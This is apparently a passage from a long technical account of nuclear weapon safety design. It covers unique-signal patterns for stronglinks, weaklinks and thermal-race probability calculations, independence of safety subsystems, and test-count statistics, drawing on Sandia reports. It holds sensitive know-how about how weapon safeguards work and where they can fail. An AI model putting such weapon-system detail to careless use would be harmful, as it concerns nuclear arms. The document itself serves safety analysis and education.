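Two methods are safer. The receiver can read one chosen bit and ignore the others, or it can choose whichever event the input resembles more closely. The second method can produce ties. For example, if A is 0000 and B is 1111, the input 0011 is equally close to both. The designer then needs a tie-breaking rule, and that rule could again introduce knowledge of the pattern.

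### Eight keystrokes for 47 events

Some aircraft consoles already had keyboards, and designers used them to enter unique signals. Mueller and colleagues analyze this method for the MC2969, the multiple-try stronglink with a 47-event pattern. The pattern consists of eight groups of identical events, so the operator typed only the number of events in each group. For the invented pattern AAABAA, someone would type 3, 1, 2. Electronics further along the channel expanded the eight digits into 47 events.

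Each digit could have at most 16 values, so the design reduced the number of possible patterns from 2⁴⁷ (about 141 trillion) to at most 16⁸ (about 4.3 billion). That is still more than the 16.8 million possible patterns of 24 events, so the reduction alone does not make the design unsafe. The more serious problem is that one keystroke produces a group of events, and the sequence of keystrokes is far more regular than a good unique signal.

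Mueller and colleagues treated each keystroke as an event and applied their usual formula, which assumes the most dangerous source whose next output depends only on its last. All but one of the keys that have a successor in the code are always followed by the same key, so each contributes a factor of 1. The exception occurs twice and has a different successor each time:

P = ½ × ½ = ¼.

For a balanced signal of 24 separate events, the same formula gives 1.2 in 10 million, about two million times lower. As with the signals Sandia rejected, one in four is the worst case, not an estimate of how often an accident would enter the code.

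The analysts who defended the design had calculated a probability of 2.3 in 10 billion by assuming that all 16 keys were equally likely at every step. Cooper changed the assumptions slightly. He considered only the seven keys in the code and, based on the keyboard's layout, gave some of them a chance of one half or three quarters of following another. The probability rose to about 0.004, more than ten million times the analysts' figure. He does not consider his own figure reliable either, but the comparison shows how much the original estimate depended on assuming equal chances.

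Perry D'Antonio, a colleague of Cooper's, asked the analysts whether surrounding the keyboard with many more unused keys would make it seem safer. Under their assumption it would, because each extra key would reduce the calculated probability. Unused keys make no difference in the formula Mueller and colleagues used.

The expansion also breaks the second rule, because the electronics contain information about how the groups fit together. A swinging wire might produce ABABAB..., which would lock an ordinary stronglink almost immediately. The electronics would never send that pattern, because it has 47 groups and eight digits cannot describe it. The design removes many of the wrong patterns that would have made the weapon safe. Only about two per cent of the possible eight-digit entries produce exactly 47 events, and some of the others could leave the stronglink partly advanced without locking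 it.

The electronics that expand the short code into the full signal are often close to the weapon. In such systems, most of the channel carries only the short code, so it lacks the protection of sending the signal as separate events.

Cooper describes another design that turned five keystrokes into 48 events, enough for two stronglinks. The software was so complicated that its designers didn't notice it used only whether each digit was odd or even. As a result, 3,125 of the 100,000 possible five-digit entries, or one in 32, would have opened both stronglinks.

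A keyboard would comply with the rules if the operator pressed one of two keys for each event, but Mueller and colleagues consider this impractical because people would make mistakes. They recommend avoiding keyboards. Ten years later, Cooper wrote that keyboards were still commonly used.

### Keeping the pattern out of the aircraft

Mueller and colleagues recommend storing the pattern in a separate component that the operator inserts only when the weapon is to be used. It could be a plug with a memory chip, a tape cassette, a smart card or a printed bar code. Cooper prefers a "ROM key", a read-only memory that the crew keeps in a sealed place away from the communication system.

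When the operator inserts the component, a reader sends the component's events into the channel one at a time. Without the component, the reader has no pattern to send. Engineers can therefore treat the reader as the first part of the channel and do not have to predict how it would behave in an accident. This applies the principle of isolation to information. The component keeps the pattern away from the channel, as the exclusion region keeps energy away from the weapon's critical parts.

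The separation should be large enough for anyone to see. A seal wire can show whether someone has disturbed the component, and mechanical features should prevent an accidental bump from inserting it. These precautions matter because the channel cannot be relied on to block the signal. Once the operator enters the signal, that safety subsystem no longer protects the weapon in an accident.

### A public signal and a secret code

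Mueller and colleagues say the seal is meant to guard against the "friendly fiddler", someone who touches the controls without meaning harm, not a determined adversary. Permissive action links (PALs), devices that require a secret code, are meant to prevent unauthorized use.

Merritt and Kestly (1980), in *CM-458/U Signal Comparator*, describe a Sandia device that checks whether an aircraft sends the unique signal correctly. They write that the pattern is always the same, is unclassified and exists only for safety. Technicians used a different tester for PAL patterns.

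Neither kind of code can replace the other. Anyone with the published pattern and access to the right equipment could send it deliberately, while a secret code that is hard to guess may be easy for a faulty circuit to generate.

### Holding the signal and checking it

Some bombs have an electronic memory, called a buffer, in front of a single-try stronglink. The buffer departs from the rules because it contains the whole pattern, so engineers have to treat it as safety-critical.

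The crew also need to know what the buffer contains so that they can resend the signal if, for example, an event has changed on the way. But equipment can confirm that the signal is correct only by comparing it with the correct pattern, and keeping that pattern permanently in the aircraft would break the second rule.

Mueller and colleagues solve this by keeping the reference copy in the separate component. When the crew check the buffer, the weapon's processor sends the contents back to the control panel. It may pack all 24 events into one message because it is reading the buffer, not filling it. Equipment at the panel first compares the contents with the "safe" contents, a harmless pattern that it can store permanently. If they match, the panel shows "safe". If they differ and the component is absent, the panel shows "unknown" or "not safe". It can show "enabled" only if the component is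 present and the contents match the real pattern.

Several weapons have instead used a one-way transform, a calculation that is easy to perform but hard to reverse. The weapon's processor transforms the contents of the buffer, and other equipment compares the result with a stored transform of the correct pattern. The aircraft therefore does not have to store the pattern itself.

Engineers cannot be certain that no damaged circuit could reverse the calculation. Cooper compares this to certifying an encryption method without knowing every possible way to break it. An electronic check may also allow repeated tries, whereas a single-try stronglink locks after the first wrong event. Cooper very roughly estimates that one transform takes 20 milliseconds, which would allow about 130 million tries in a month. If each try had the worst-case probability of matching a balanced 24-event signal, 1.2 in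 10 million, we would expect about 16 matches. A match would not open the stronglink unless another fault passed that pattern on to it.

### Testing without the real signal

Merritt and Kestly's device tested an aircraft with the real signal. Technicians connected it to the weapon's cable in place of a bomb, and it checked the voltages, the length of each pulse and the order of the events. Sandia's contractor delivered 56 of them to the Air Force in 1977.

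By 1992, Mueller and colleagues had ruled out using the real signal for routine testing and training, in case equipment stored it. Cooper adds that even computer memory that should lose its contents without power may start up with the data entered last or most often.

Mueller and colleagues suggest sending the regular test signal described earlier, ABB repeated eight times, and then its opposite, BAA repeated eight times. Together, the tests show that the channel can carry both an A and a B at each of the 24 positions. Unlike the older device, they do not check that the source contains the right pattern.

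## Making a vital part fail first in a fire or crash

A well-chosen signal protects a weapon only while the stronglink that checks it is intact. If a fire warps the gate or melts a hole in the barrier, stray energy can reach the critical parts without any signal. Jet fuel and rocket propellant fires are among the most common accidents, according to Weaver, and even the most exotic alloys may weaken or melt in them.

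Designers therefore arrange for the fire to disable the weapon first. Wolfgang compares this to a sprinkler, in which a small tube melts and releases the water long before the fire could damage the steel head. A weaklink also melts early, but its failure leaves the weapon unable to detonate.

### What a weaklink has to do

A common weaklink is the firing set's capacitor, which stores charge on two conductors separated by an insulator. Its materials melt at a fairly low temperature.

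A part has to meet four conditions to serve as a weaklink. The first is that the weapon cannot detonate without it. If the firing set had a second capacitor that could do the same job, melting one would not prevent detonation.

The failure also has to be irreversible. A fire may burn out while a damaged cable nearby is still live. If the capacitor recovered as it cooled, the weapon could end up with a ruined stronglink and a working firing set.

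The third condition is that the part fails at a known stress, well below what the stronglinks and barrier can withstand. Donnell wants this prediction to rest on "first principles of physics and chemistry", such as a melting temperature or the tensile strength of a metal. Analysts in the 1960s had also relied on the melting of a material with a well-known melting point, solder. But molten solder can either break a circuit or connect two others, depending on where it runs. The capacitor is a better choice because it can't work once its insulation melts.

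Finally, the weaklink has to be exposed to the same environment as the stronglink it protects. A capacitor that melts at 200 degrees gives no protection if it is still at 100 degrees when the stronglink fails at 600. This is the hardest condition to meet, because it depends on the layout of the whole weapon and on where the fire burns.

A thermal weaklink does nothing in an accident without heat. Weaver writes that Sandia's approach typically calls for at least one thermal weaklink and also encourages mechanical ones, which fail under impact or crushing. The same conditions apply to a mechanical weaklink, which has to break at a lower force than the stronglink or barrier and has to be where the force will reach it. The second condition may be hard to meet, because heat spreads but a steel beam can crush one side of a weapon and leave the other untouched.

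Mechanical damage can also defeat the protection against fire. If a crash breaks a stronglink and leaves the capacitor intact, the weapon has lost its assured safety before the fire starts. Donnell advises assuming that hazards come in the worst possible order, so either the stronglink has to survive the crash or a mechanical weaklink has to fail during it.

### A downed power line, with and without a fire

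Wolfgang explains the separate roles of stronglinks and weaklinks with an imaginary warhead. Energy must pass through three switches in a row, each with at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of closing prematurely. One is an ordinary safety switch and the other two are stronglinks, which he draws as a combination lock and a padlock. Behind them is the weaklink, which he draws as an ice cream bar.

In his first accident, the warhead is on the road when it comes into contact with a downed power line. Wolfgang assumes that the accident has damaged the ordinary switch and that current can get around it. Both stronglinks still work. If their failures are independent, the chance that both let the current through is

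1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000,

which meets the limit for accidents. The ice cream bar is intact and provides no protection. If current did get past the stronglinks, the warhead would still be able to use it.

In the second accident, the vehicle's fuel also catches fire. The stronglinks protect the warhead at first, but the one-in-a-thousand figure no longer applies as they heat up. Wolfgang says only that they then give less protection, by an unknown amount. By then the weaklink should have failed, so it no longer matters whether the stronglinks hold.

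The only dangerous combination is a set of stronglinks that no longer hold and a weaklink that still works. A small fire that goes out early may never melt the weaklink, but it should not damage the stronglinks either if all the parts heat up together. Designers therefore only have to ensure that any fire that destroys the stronglinks destroys the weaklink first.

Wolfgang credits the weaklink with keeping the warhead within the one-in-a-million limit during the fire, but he gives no calculation. Instead, he asks whether a steel lock or an ice cream bar would melt faster. A real stronglink and capacitor differ less in heat resistance than a lock and an ice cream bar, and one may be closer to the flames.

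### The thermal race as a probability

Engineers call this comparison the thermal race. Helton, Johnson and Oberkampf (2004), in *Probability of Loss of Assured Safety in Temperature Dependent Systems*, a report for Sandia, worked out how to calculate the chance of losing it. For one weaklink and one stronglink, let W be the time at which the weaklink fails and S the time at which the stronglink fails. The probability of loss of assured safety, or PLOAS, is

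PLOAS = P(S < W).

PLOAS is not the probability of a detonation, because a stronglink can fail without letting energy through, and there may be no energy outside it. The chance that the race is lost and a detonation follows is PLOAS multiplied by the chance of everything else that would still have to happen. Helton and colleagues call "weaklink failure" an oxymoron, because the safety system has succeeded when the weaklink fails.

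PLOAS always refers to one particular accident, such as a fire with well-defined properties, as Helton, Johnson and Oberkampf (2007) emphasize in *Effect of Delayed Link Failure on Probability of Loss of Assured Safety*. An analyst first calculates how the temperature of each part rises in that fire. The analyst then describes how the failure temperature varies from one manufactured part to the next. Together these give the distributions of W and S. If the two parts vary independently,

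PLOAS = ∫ f_S(t) × [1 − F_W(t)] dt.

Here f_S(t) is the probability density of the stronglink's failure time, and F_W(t) is the probability that the weaklink has failed by time t. At each moment, the formula multiplies the chance that the stronglink fails then by the chance that the weaklink is still working, and the integral adds up these products over the course of the fire.

The 2004 report begins with a simple case. A weaklink is equally likely to fail at any temperature between 200 and 600 °C, and a stronglink at any temperature between 500 and 1,000 °C. Both start at 100 °C, and the weaklink warms by 2 degrees a minute and the stronglink by 2.1. PLOAS is then 0.037. If both warmed at the same rate, it would be 0.025, so heating the stronglink 5 per cent faster than the weaklink raises the risk by about half.

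A second case uses temperature curves shaped like those from detailed models of fires. The weaklink fails at 310 °C on average, with a standard deviation of 8 degrees, and the stronglink at 560 °C, with a standard deviation of 18. If both parts were always at the same temperature, the gap of 250 degrees would make it practically impossible for the stronglink to fail first. But the stronglink heats up faster. When the weaklink reaches 310 °C, after about 12 minutes, the stronglink is already at about 475 °C. The stronglink reaches 560 °C only three minutes later, and PLOAS is 1.5 in 100,000.

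The two melting points are far apart, but the parts reach them within a short time of each other, so a designer who compared only the melting points would badly overestimate the safety margin.

### Several weaklinks and stronglinks

With more links, the analyst first has to decide what counts as losing the race. Suppose that two stronglinks are in series, so energy gets through only if both fail, and that either of two weaklinks can disable the weapon by itself. Assured safety is then lost only if the last stronglink fails before the first weaklink. For any number of independent links in this arrangement,

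PLOAS = Σ_k ∫ f_Sk(t) × ∏_(l≠k) F_Sl(t) × ∏_j [1 − F_Wj(t)] dt.

Each term of the sum covers the case in which stronglink k fails last. The first product is the chance that all the other stronglinks have already failed, and the second is the chance that every weaklink still works.

Other arrangements need other definitions. Helton, Pilch and Sallaberry (2013), in *Probability of Loss of Assured Safety in Systems with Multiple Time-Dependent Failure*, list four, along with a simple value for checking each calculation. The check assumes that all the links are identical, so that every order of failure is equally likely:

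| Assured safety is lost if | Condition | Check value for two weaklinks and two stronglinks |
|---|---|---|
| all stronglinks fail before any weaklink | last S < first W | 1/6 |
| any stronglink fails before any weaklink | first S < first W | 1/2 |
| all stronglinks fail before all weaklinks have failed | last S < last W | 1/2 |
| any stronglink fails before all weaklinks have failed | first S < last W | 5/6 |

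No real weaklink is identical to a stronglink, so these values are useful only for testing the computer program. But changing the definition changes the result for the same four parts by a factor of five.

The method works for any property that changes during the accident, such as temperature or pressure, and different links may fail for different reasons. In one of the 2013 report's examples, three stronglinks fail under rising pressure, at levels that depend on their temperature, while the weaklink fails from heat alone.

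### An invented race, and a hot spot

Suppose that in a certain fire the weaklink fails after 15 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 2 minutes, and the stronglink after 30 minutes, with a standard deviation of 3, and that the two times are independent and normally distributed. These figures are invented and are not those of any weapon.

The difference S − W is what Helton, Brooks and Sallaberry call a failure time margin in *Margins associated with loss of assured safety*. It too has a normal distribution, with a mean of 30 − 15 = 15 minutes and a standard deviation of √(2² + 3²) ≈ 3.6 minutes. The weapon loses the race if the margin falls below zero, which is 15/3.6, or about 4.2, standard deviations below the mean. So

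PLOAS = Φ(−15/√13) ≈ 1.6 in 100,000,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Now suppose that the flames play directly on the stronglink, or that burning fuel collects beneath it. Its average failure time falls from 30 minutes to 20, while the weaklink, in a cooler part of the weapon, still takes 15. The average margin is now 5 minutes, and

PLOAS = Φ(−5/√13) ≈ 0.083,

or about 8 in 100. The weaklink still fails first on average, and neither part has changed. Yet the risk of losing the race is some 5,000 times higher.

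The second figure is more trustworthy than the first. Without the hot spot, the stronglink can fail first only if both parts behave very unusually. The most likely way for this to happen is that the weaklink lasts almost 20 minutes and the stronglink fails more than three standard deviations early. Nobody could test enough parts to know whether such extremes occur. If manufacturing controls kept every part within three standard deviations of its average, no weaklink would last beyond 21 minutes and no stronglink would fail before then, so PLOAS would be zero. With the hot spot, the same limits would leave PLOAS at about 8 in 100, because the two parts' ranges of failure times overlap widely.

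Helton, Pilch and Sallaberry similarly warn of serious errors they have seen in important analyses that used distributions with infinite tails without cutting off the physically impossible values. In a thermal race, the calculated probability that the stronglink fails before the weaklink can come entirely from those tails.

Analysts may also know too little about the fire or the materials to choose a distribution. The 2004 report treats this ignorance separately from the variation between parts, and repeats the calculation for many possible sets of inputs to give a range of values for PLOAS. *Evidence Theory Representations for Properties Associated With Weak Link/ Strong Link Systems* (Helton, Brooks and Darby, 2021) applies a method that does not require a single distribution. The method gives a lower figure, called belief, for how far the evidence supports a statement, and an upper figure,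 called plausibility, for how far the evidence leaves it possible. If the two are far apart, the analyst knows too little to justify a precise probability.

### Putting the weaklink where the heat is

A designer might respond to the hot spot by adding a second weaklink. Either weaklink can disable the weapon, so the stronglink would now have to fail before both for assured safety to be lost. If the second weaklink is identical to the first, fails independently and is also in the cooler part of the weapon, PLOAS falls from about 8 in 100 to about 4 in 100, which is a small improvement for adding another vital part.

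Moving the original weaklink next to the stronglink works much better. The hot spot made the stronglink fail in two thirds of the usual time. If it speeds up the weaklink's heating by the same factor, the weaklink still fails first on average, after 10 minutes compared with 20 for the stronglink. The variations in failure time also shrink by a third, so PLOAS returns to 1.6 in 100,000.

This is why Plummer and Greenwood write that weaklinks should ideally be right beside the stronglinks. In Sandia's first generation, they were not always that close. In the second, engineers put the two magnetic stronglinks in the middle of the firing set and kept the capacitor as the weaklink. Livermore's pellet was already inside the stronglink it protected.

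Ideally, each of a weapon's two stronglinks would have its own weaklink. Plummer and Greenwood say that this is not always possible, because space is short and not every kind of weaklink is acceptable. Sharing a weaklink adds a risk that is easy to miss. Suppose that two stronglinks are in the hot spot and both depend on the same distant capacitor, and that each has a chance of about 8 in 100 of failing before the capacitor does. The chance that both fail before it is about 16 in 1,000, rather than the roughly 7 in 1,000 given by multiplying the two chances, because a capacitor that lasts unusually long gives both stronglinks more time to fail.

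A capacitor may reach its melting temperature some time before enough material has melted to disable it. The 2007 report therefore adds a delay between when a link reaches its failure temperature and when it fails. A delay in the weaklink makes it more likely that the stronglink will fail first, while a delay in the stronglink makes this less likely. An analyst who assumes that both links fail instantly may be too optimistic.

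### The cost to reliability

A weaklink that fails in ordinary service turns the weapon into a dud. Wolfgang stresses that the weaklink has to be intact, of the right size and shape, and fully functional when the weapon is used. Its failure temperature therefore has to be well above any temperature the weapon reaches in normal service, but it also has to be well below the temperature at which the stronglinks fail.

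Changing that temperature in either direction has a drawback. Suppose the designers in the invented example worry about duds and choose a tougher capacitor that lasts 20 minutes in the fire instead of 15. If nothing else changes and there is no hot spot, PLOAS rises from 1.6 in 100,000 to about 3 in 1,000. A more delicate capacitor would lower PLOAS but would be more likely to fail when the military needed the weapon.

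The weapon needs a firing capacitor anyway, so using it as the weaklink doesn't add a part. The designers only have to accept a capacitor that withstands less heat than it otherwise might. A separate mechanical weaklink could be an extra part that has to work every time. If it failed in normal use once in 1,000 times, it would by itself turn one weapon in 1,000 into a dud.

Neither Weaver nor Wolfgang gives a figure for how much weaklinks have reduced reliability. The reduction occurs only in normal environments, which engineers can test far more thoroughly than fires and crashes.

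## Keeping two safety subsystems independent

Sandia's engineers meet the limit of one in a million by multiplying the failure probabilities of separate safety subsystems, each consisting of a stronglink, its signal and the features that support them. The result is correct only if the subsystems fail independently. Two safeguards that have something in common can be more likely to fail together than their separate probabilities suggest, as two stronglinks are when they rely on the same distant capacitor. Independence, which Weaver calls the fourth "I" of ENDS, means arranging the subsystems so that no single cause defeats more than one of them.

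### Why engineers build two subsystems instead of one

Wolfgang explains that a single safety device that fails only once in a million accidents would be much harder and more expensive to build than two that each fail once in a thousand. Its failure rate would also be almost impossible to verify, because the tests would use up tens or hundreds of thousands of parts, far more than the factory would ever make for the weapons.

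Darby (2011), in *Techniques to Evaluate the Importance of Common Cause Degradation*, describes three subsystems in a weapon: arming, intent and trajectory. Each may fail at most once in a thousand times. All three count in normal environments, but engineers qualify only the intent and trajectory subsystems for accidents. If the subsystems are independent, the figures are

- normal environments: 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = one in a billion;
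- abnormal environments: 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = one in a million.

Failure here means letting energy through without an order. A stronglink that still blocks energy after an order has been given makes the weapon less reliable but no less safe.

Darby also gives a limit of one in 10,000 for each component that matters to safety. A subsystem could therefore contain up to ten such components, each at its limit and each able to defeat the subsystem by itself, without the total probability exceeding one in a thousand.

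### What the multiplication assumes

The general rule for two failures is

P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first has failed).

Engineers may use one in a thousand for the second factor only if the first subsystem's failure does not change the second's chance of failing. In *Nuclear Safety Design Principles & the Concept of Independence*, Brewer (2014) calls two subsystems independent if learning that one has failed gives an analyst no information about whether the other has.

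The safeguards at Goldsboro were not independent in this sense. Parker Jones counted three of the four as giving no protection once the bomber broke up. An analyst who assigned each of those three a one-in-a-thousand chance of failure and multiplied the probabilities would have put the chance of losing all three at one in a billion.

Even a small overlap has a large effect. Suppose that each subsystem fails once in a thousand accidents, and that 1 per cent of these failures have a cause that always defeats the other subsystem too. The remaining 99 per cent are independent. Then

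P(both fail) = 0.01 × 1/1,000 + (0.99 × 1/1,000)² ≈ 11 in a million.

The first term, the shared cause, contributes 10 in a million, and the second contributes about one in a million. If the first subsystem has failed, the chance that the second has also failed is about one in 90, rather than one in a thousand.

Adding a third subsystem exposed to the same shared cause would reduce the total only from 11 in a million to 10, whereas halving the shared fraction to 0.5 per cent would reduce it to 6. Shared causes matter even more for the normal-environment limit. If 1 per cent of failures were common to all three subsystems, the probability would again be about 10 in a million, or 10,000 times that limit.

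If two independent subsystems each fail once in 1,000 accidents, both fail together once in a million. That is already the limit, so any shared cause of failure would push the total over it. Sandia's goal for each subsystem was a failure rate between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000. At the stricter rate, the total would be almost exactly at the limit if 1 per cent of each subsystem's failures came from a shared cause.

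Subsystems can also fail together because some accidents are worse than others. Suppose that one accident in 100 is severe, and that each subsystem has a one-in-ten chance of failing in a severe accident and never fails in a mild one. Each then fails in one accident in a thousand on average. Even if the two fail independently within a severe accident, both fail in one accident in 10,000, which is a hundred times more often than you would get by multiplying the averages. Mueller and colleagues avoid this error by applying the subsystem limit to every credible combination of accident conditions. The subsystems in this example would not qualify, because each has a one-in-ten chance of failing in a severe accident, despite its low average.

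### What two subsystems can have in common

Under a rule that Perry D'Antonio of Sandia wrote in 1998, no single event may damage or bypass both subsystems, and the failure of one may not start a chain of events that defeats the other (quoted in Brewer, 2009, *The Concept of Independence in Weapon Safety*).

When one cause makes several parts fail, Sandia's engineers usually call it a common-mode failure. In 2014 Brewer proposed using that term only when the parts fail in a similar way, as when a maintenance worker follows a faulty procedure and leaves three identical valves open. He uses "common-cause failure" for the wider group, in which the parts may fail differently. Lightning, for example, might short-circuit one part, melt another and drive a solenoid in a third to an unsafe position. The distinction matters to designers because parts that work differently are unlikely to fail in the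 same way, but may still all fail from a single cause such as lightning.

Identical mechanisms are the most obvious thing to avoid, because a blow that shears a pin in one stronglink will probably shear the same pin in a copy beside it. Plummer and Greenwood write that designers therefore generally put two different types of mechanism in series. Brewer's 2009 list of remedies also includes using different materials and shapes, and orienting otherwise similar parts differently. If one device sits at right angles to the other, a blow from one direction will not push their moving parts the same way.

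The two gates may also control the same form of energy. A voltage high enough to jump across one set of open contacts might jump across a second set too. Pairing electrical contacts with Livermore's detonator stronglink avoids this, because that stronglink blocks an explosion instead of a current.

Distance between two devices protects against a falling beam or a local hot spot destroying both, and a barrier between them can do the same. If the subsystems share a weaklink, the remedy is to give each stronglink its own.

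Designers can also separate the subsystems in time. In an example from Brewer, a lock in one subsystem moves against a thick fluid and takes ten seconds to operate. A spring-loaded pin in the other latches again unless the next action follows within 0.3 seconds. The slow lock has to operate first, so an accident would have to supply a long, steady input to the first subsystem and then a quick one to the second.

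None of these measures helps if the same human error affects both devices. Two different stronglinks may go through the same faulty test, or be checked by inspectors with the same poor training. Brewer recommends using different design teams, plus separate reviewers who look specifically for dependencies between the designs. He also warns that people who check someone else's work are much more likely to make errors than the person who did it, because they do not expect to find much wrong.

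A defect can also affect many weapons at once, for instance if a material ages badly throughout the stockpile. Darby illustrates this with 1,000 weapons that each have a one-in-ten chance of not working. If they fail independently, about 100 will fail, and the chance that 130 or more do is only about 1.3 in 1,000. If a single cause decides the outcome for all, the average is still 100, but there is a one-in-ten chance that all 1,000 fail.

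Darby proposes a quick screening rule for safety that treats every item with the suspected defect as already failed. Analysts must investigate further if the defect affects more than 0.1 per cent of a type of subsystem (more than five in a population of 5,000). For a single safety component or a whole weapon, two affected items are enough to require further investigation. The rule is deliberately cautious, since most defects will not make failure certain.

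### Choosing two signals for one weapon

Two stronglinks with different mechanisms are still not independent if the same signal opens both, because one stray connection could carry an accidentally generated signal from the first to the second. The two signals have to differ in the order of their pulses, not just in the kind of pulse, because equipment along the way may convert one kind into the other.

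Partial overlap is also a risk. If two 24-event patterns begin with the same 12 events, a fault that sends the first half of one signal to the wrong stronglink leaves that stronglink halfway through its pattern. With A and B equally likely, the chance of getting the other 12 events right is one in 4,096, compared with one in 16.8 million for the whole pattern.

Mueller and colleagues therefore want any string of events that appears in both patterns to be as short as possible. They pay particular attention to strings that occupy the same position in both patterns, as in this example. If a shared string came later in the second pattern, a stronglink that received it at the start would probably receive a wrong event and lock.

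They also treat a pattern as the same as its complement, in which every A becomes a B and every B an A. For example, ABBAB and BAABA differ in every event, but a fault that swapped the A and B wires would turn one into the other.

Different weapon designs that might be aboard the same ship or aircraft may use the same stronglink and pattern, provided that they serve the same purpose in each. But engineers do not use one weapon's intent pattern as another's trajectory pattern. If they did, a crew sending one bomb's intent signal before release would also be putting another's trajectory signal into the aircraft's wiring, where a single misdirected connection could deliver it to the second bomb.

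A person who enters both signals can also be a shared cause of failure. In 2009 Brewer asked whether two people should enter one pattern each or one person should enter both, 48 events in all. With one person, a single mistaken decision could open both stronglinks. Brewer's guidance is to require at least two distinct human actions and to separate the two patterns by as much time as is practical. The keyboard design that produced both signals from one entry of five keystrokes did the opposite.

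### Where designers had to compromise

Besides separate weaklinks, Plummer and Greenwood would like the two stronglinks to have different mechanisms and different ways of passing energy. They admit that this is "not always done", partly because space is limited.

The dual magnetic stronglink, which in 1998 was in the newest weapon in the stockpile, departed far from this ideal because its two stronglinks had the same kind of gate, form of energy, location and thermal weaklink.

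Putting the stronglinks beside their capacitor made sense because the capacitor is then more likely to fail first in a fire. In the earlier invented example, two stronglinks in a hot spot both failed before a distant capacitor about 16 times in 1,000. With the capacitor beside them, each stronglink had only a 1.6 in 100,000 chance of failing before it, so the chance that both did was no higher than that, even if they always failed together. Moving the shared weaklink closer reduced the risk about a thousandfold in this example, although the stronglinks were no more independent than before.

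This argument does not apply to a crash without a fire, because the capacitor stays cool and works normally. Safety then depends on the stronglinks alone, and a blow to the middle of the firing set could reach both. Multiplying one in a thousand by one in a thousand therefore requires other evidence that such a blow would not open both gates. Plummer and Greenwood do not explain how the designers justified this, or how they reconciled two similar gates with the general practice of using different types.

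The later W76-1 has two different kinds of stronglink, one electrical and one magnetic, though independence may or may not have been the reason for the choice.

### The cost of making things different

When all the copies of a safety subsystem share a weakness, adding a third copy barely reduces the total risk. Making the subsystems different in a way that removes part of the weakness reduces the risk almost in proportion to the part removed.

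But differences add complexity, and Weaver warns that independence becomes harder to achieve as complexity grows. Two types of stronglink need separate drawings, tools, tests and training, which gives people more opportunities for error. Extra parts may also connect the subsystems in new ways. For example, a circuit that reports the position of both stronglinks is wired to both, so a fault in it might affect them together. Brewer therefore favours the "most concise arrangement of safety design features" that can meet the requirement.

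An added safeguard may also weaken existing ones, without physically affecting them, by changing how people behave. Brewer's 2009 slides describe managers who speed up production after adding inspectors, and parents who become less careful with medicine in "child-proof" bottles.

Different designs also do not protect against a mistake in the requirements. If two teams work from a specification that omits a hazard, they may produce different devices that are both vulnerable to it. Software engineers have investigated a similar concern by having separate teams write programs for the same task.

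Engineers in other industries have studied common-cause failure for decades without fully working out how to prevent it. SaRS's *Dependent Failure Analysis*, a chapter of a British defence reliability manual, cites a 1979 study of common-mode failures. More than 30 years later, researchers in the reactor division of Oak Ridge National Laboratory were still listing what engineers did not know about preventing such failures (Wood, Pullum and colleagues, *Common-Cause Failure Mitigation Practices and Knowledge Gaps*, 2012).

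The British chapter recommends fault trees as an objective way to analyze these failures. An analyst can enter a shared cause as a single event that defeats both subsystems, which avoids the mistake of multiplying their failure probabilities as if they were independent. However, the tree can include only the shared causes that someone has thought of.

A difference between two safety subsystems is worth adding when it removes a shared weakness that the designer can name. Livermore's detonator stronglink was worth adding because it protected against stray energy on the detonator cables. A difference introduced only for variety may add more connections and opportunities for error than it removes.

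Accident records are too sparse to establish whether two subsystems are independent, so Brewer asks analysts to defend each claim of independence in writing. They have to complete a sentence saying that accidentally generating one thing does not help remove the protection another provides, and then list the reasons. The reasons should cover differences in how the subsystems work and when they operate, as well as what physically separates them.

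He also suggests asking what the designers would have to change if they chose a different enabling signal or form of energy. If they would have to change both safety features, the two may depend on something in common.

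## Showing that the safety claim holds

A written case for independence is one part of a larger argument that a weapon is safe. As Brewer describes the process, the designers assert that the weapon's failure rate is within the limit of one in a million and explain why, and other people challenge them. Sandia does not claim to have measured this rate. After the challenges, officials release the weapon to the Defense Department in a formal statement, which may include limitations and exceptions.

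### Parts that behave as predicted

Assured safety, the requirement that a weapon stay safe even in accidents its designers did not foresee, depends on parts that respond predictably. Donnell defines predictable as "certain to happen based on knowledge and experience". Brewer lists five conditions for this. Engineers must be able to identify the property that makes a part safe, analyze it, demonstrate it in a physical test, reproduce it in the factory and verify that the finished parts have it. A capacitor whose insulation melts at a known temperature can meet all five, but a charred circuit board fails the first because nobody can name a property of it that would reliably stop a current.

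The parts should also be passive where possible. Brewer's example of an active safety feature is a car's air bag, which protects nobody unless something triggers it. A physical barrier is passive because it is already in its safe state. A weaklink has to change, but the fire that makes the change necessary also causes it.

Stevens recalls that he did not want the new approach to depend on probabilities. He wanted designers to lay the safety parts on a table, state how each would behave, and invite sceptics to challenge them.

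Accident records can refute a safety claim but cannot support one in this way. In slides on Sandia's approach, Donnell counts 25 ready/safe switches that operated inadvertently between 1961 and 1981 because of faulty equipment or human error, which is enough to show that the switches were not dependable. A record without a nuclear detonation proves much less. Weaver quotes the physicist Richard Feynman, who wrote after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger that in Russian roulette a safe first shot "is little comfort for the next".

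Unlike a fault tree filled with guessed probabilities, an argument from physics gives a sceptic something to check, such as a melting point. It still leaves engineers with assumptions to defend:

| Prediction | What physics supports | What engineers have to assume |
|---|---|---|
| The capacitor fails in a fire. | Once its insulation has melted, it cannot hold the charge that fires the detonators. | It melts before the stronglinks fail, and the factory used the right material. |
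| No current crosses the barrier. | Current needs a conducting path, and a wide enough gap stops a spark. | The designers know of every opening, and the accident does not create a new one. |
| The stronglink's wheel stays locked. | A solid tooth blocks the wheel until a large enough force moves or breaks it. | The accident produces neither such a force nor the correct signal. |

Engineers also cannot derive the figure of one in a thousand for each subsystem from physics, or use physics to guarantee the independence that lets them multiply two such figures.

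### How many tests it would take

Engineers might hope to establish the figure by testing. Suppose that a device has a probability p of failing in a certain kind of accident. The chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that p is below a limit, engineers need so many passes that a device exactly at the limit would have had no more than a 5 per cent chance of achieving them. The number of tests is

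n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

For 50 per cent confidence, it is about 0.7/p. If no test ends in failure, the numbers are:

| Limit on the probability of failure | Tests for 50 per cent confidence | Tests for 95 per cent confidence |
|---|---|---|
| one in 1,000 | about 700 | about 3,000 |
| one in a million | about 700,000 | about 3 million |
| one in a billion | about 700 million | about 3 billion |

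A single failure would raise the 3,000 tests to about 4,700.

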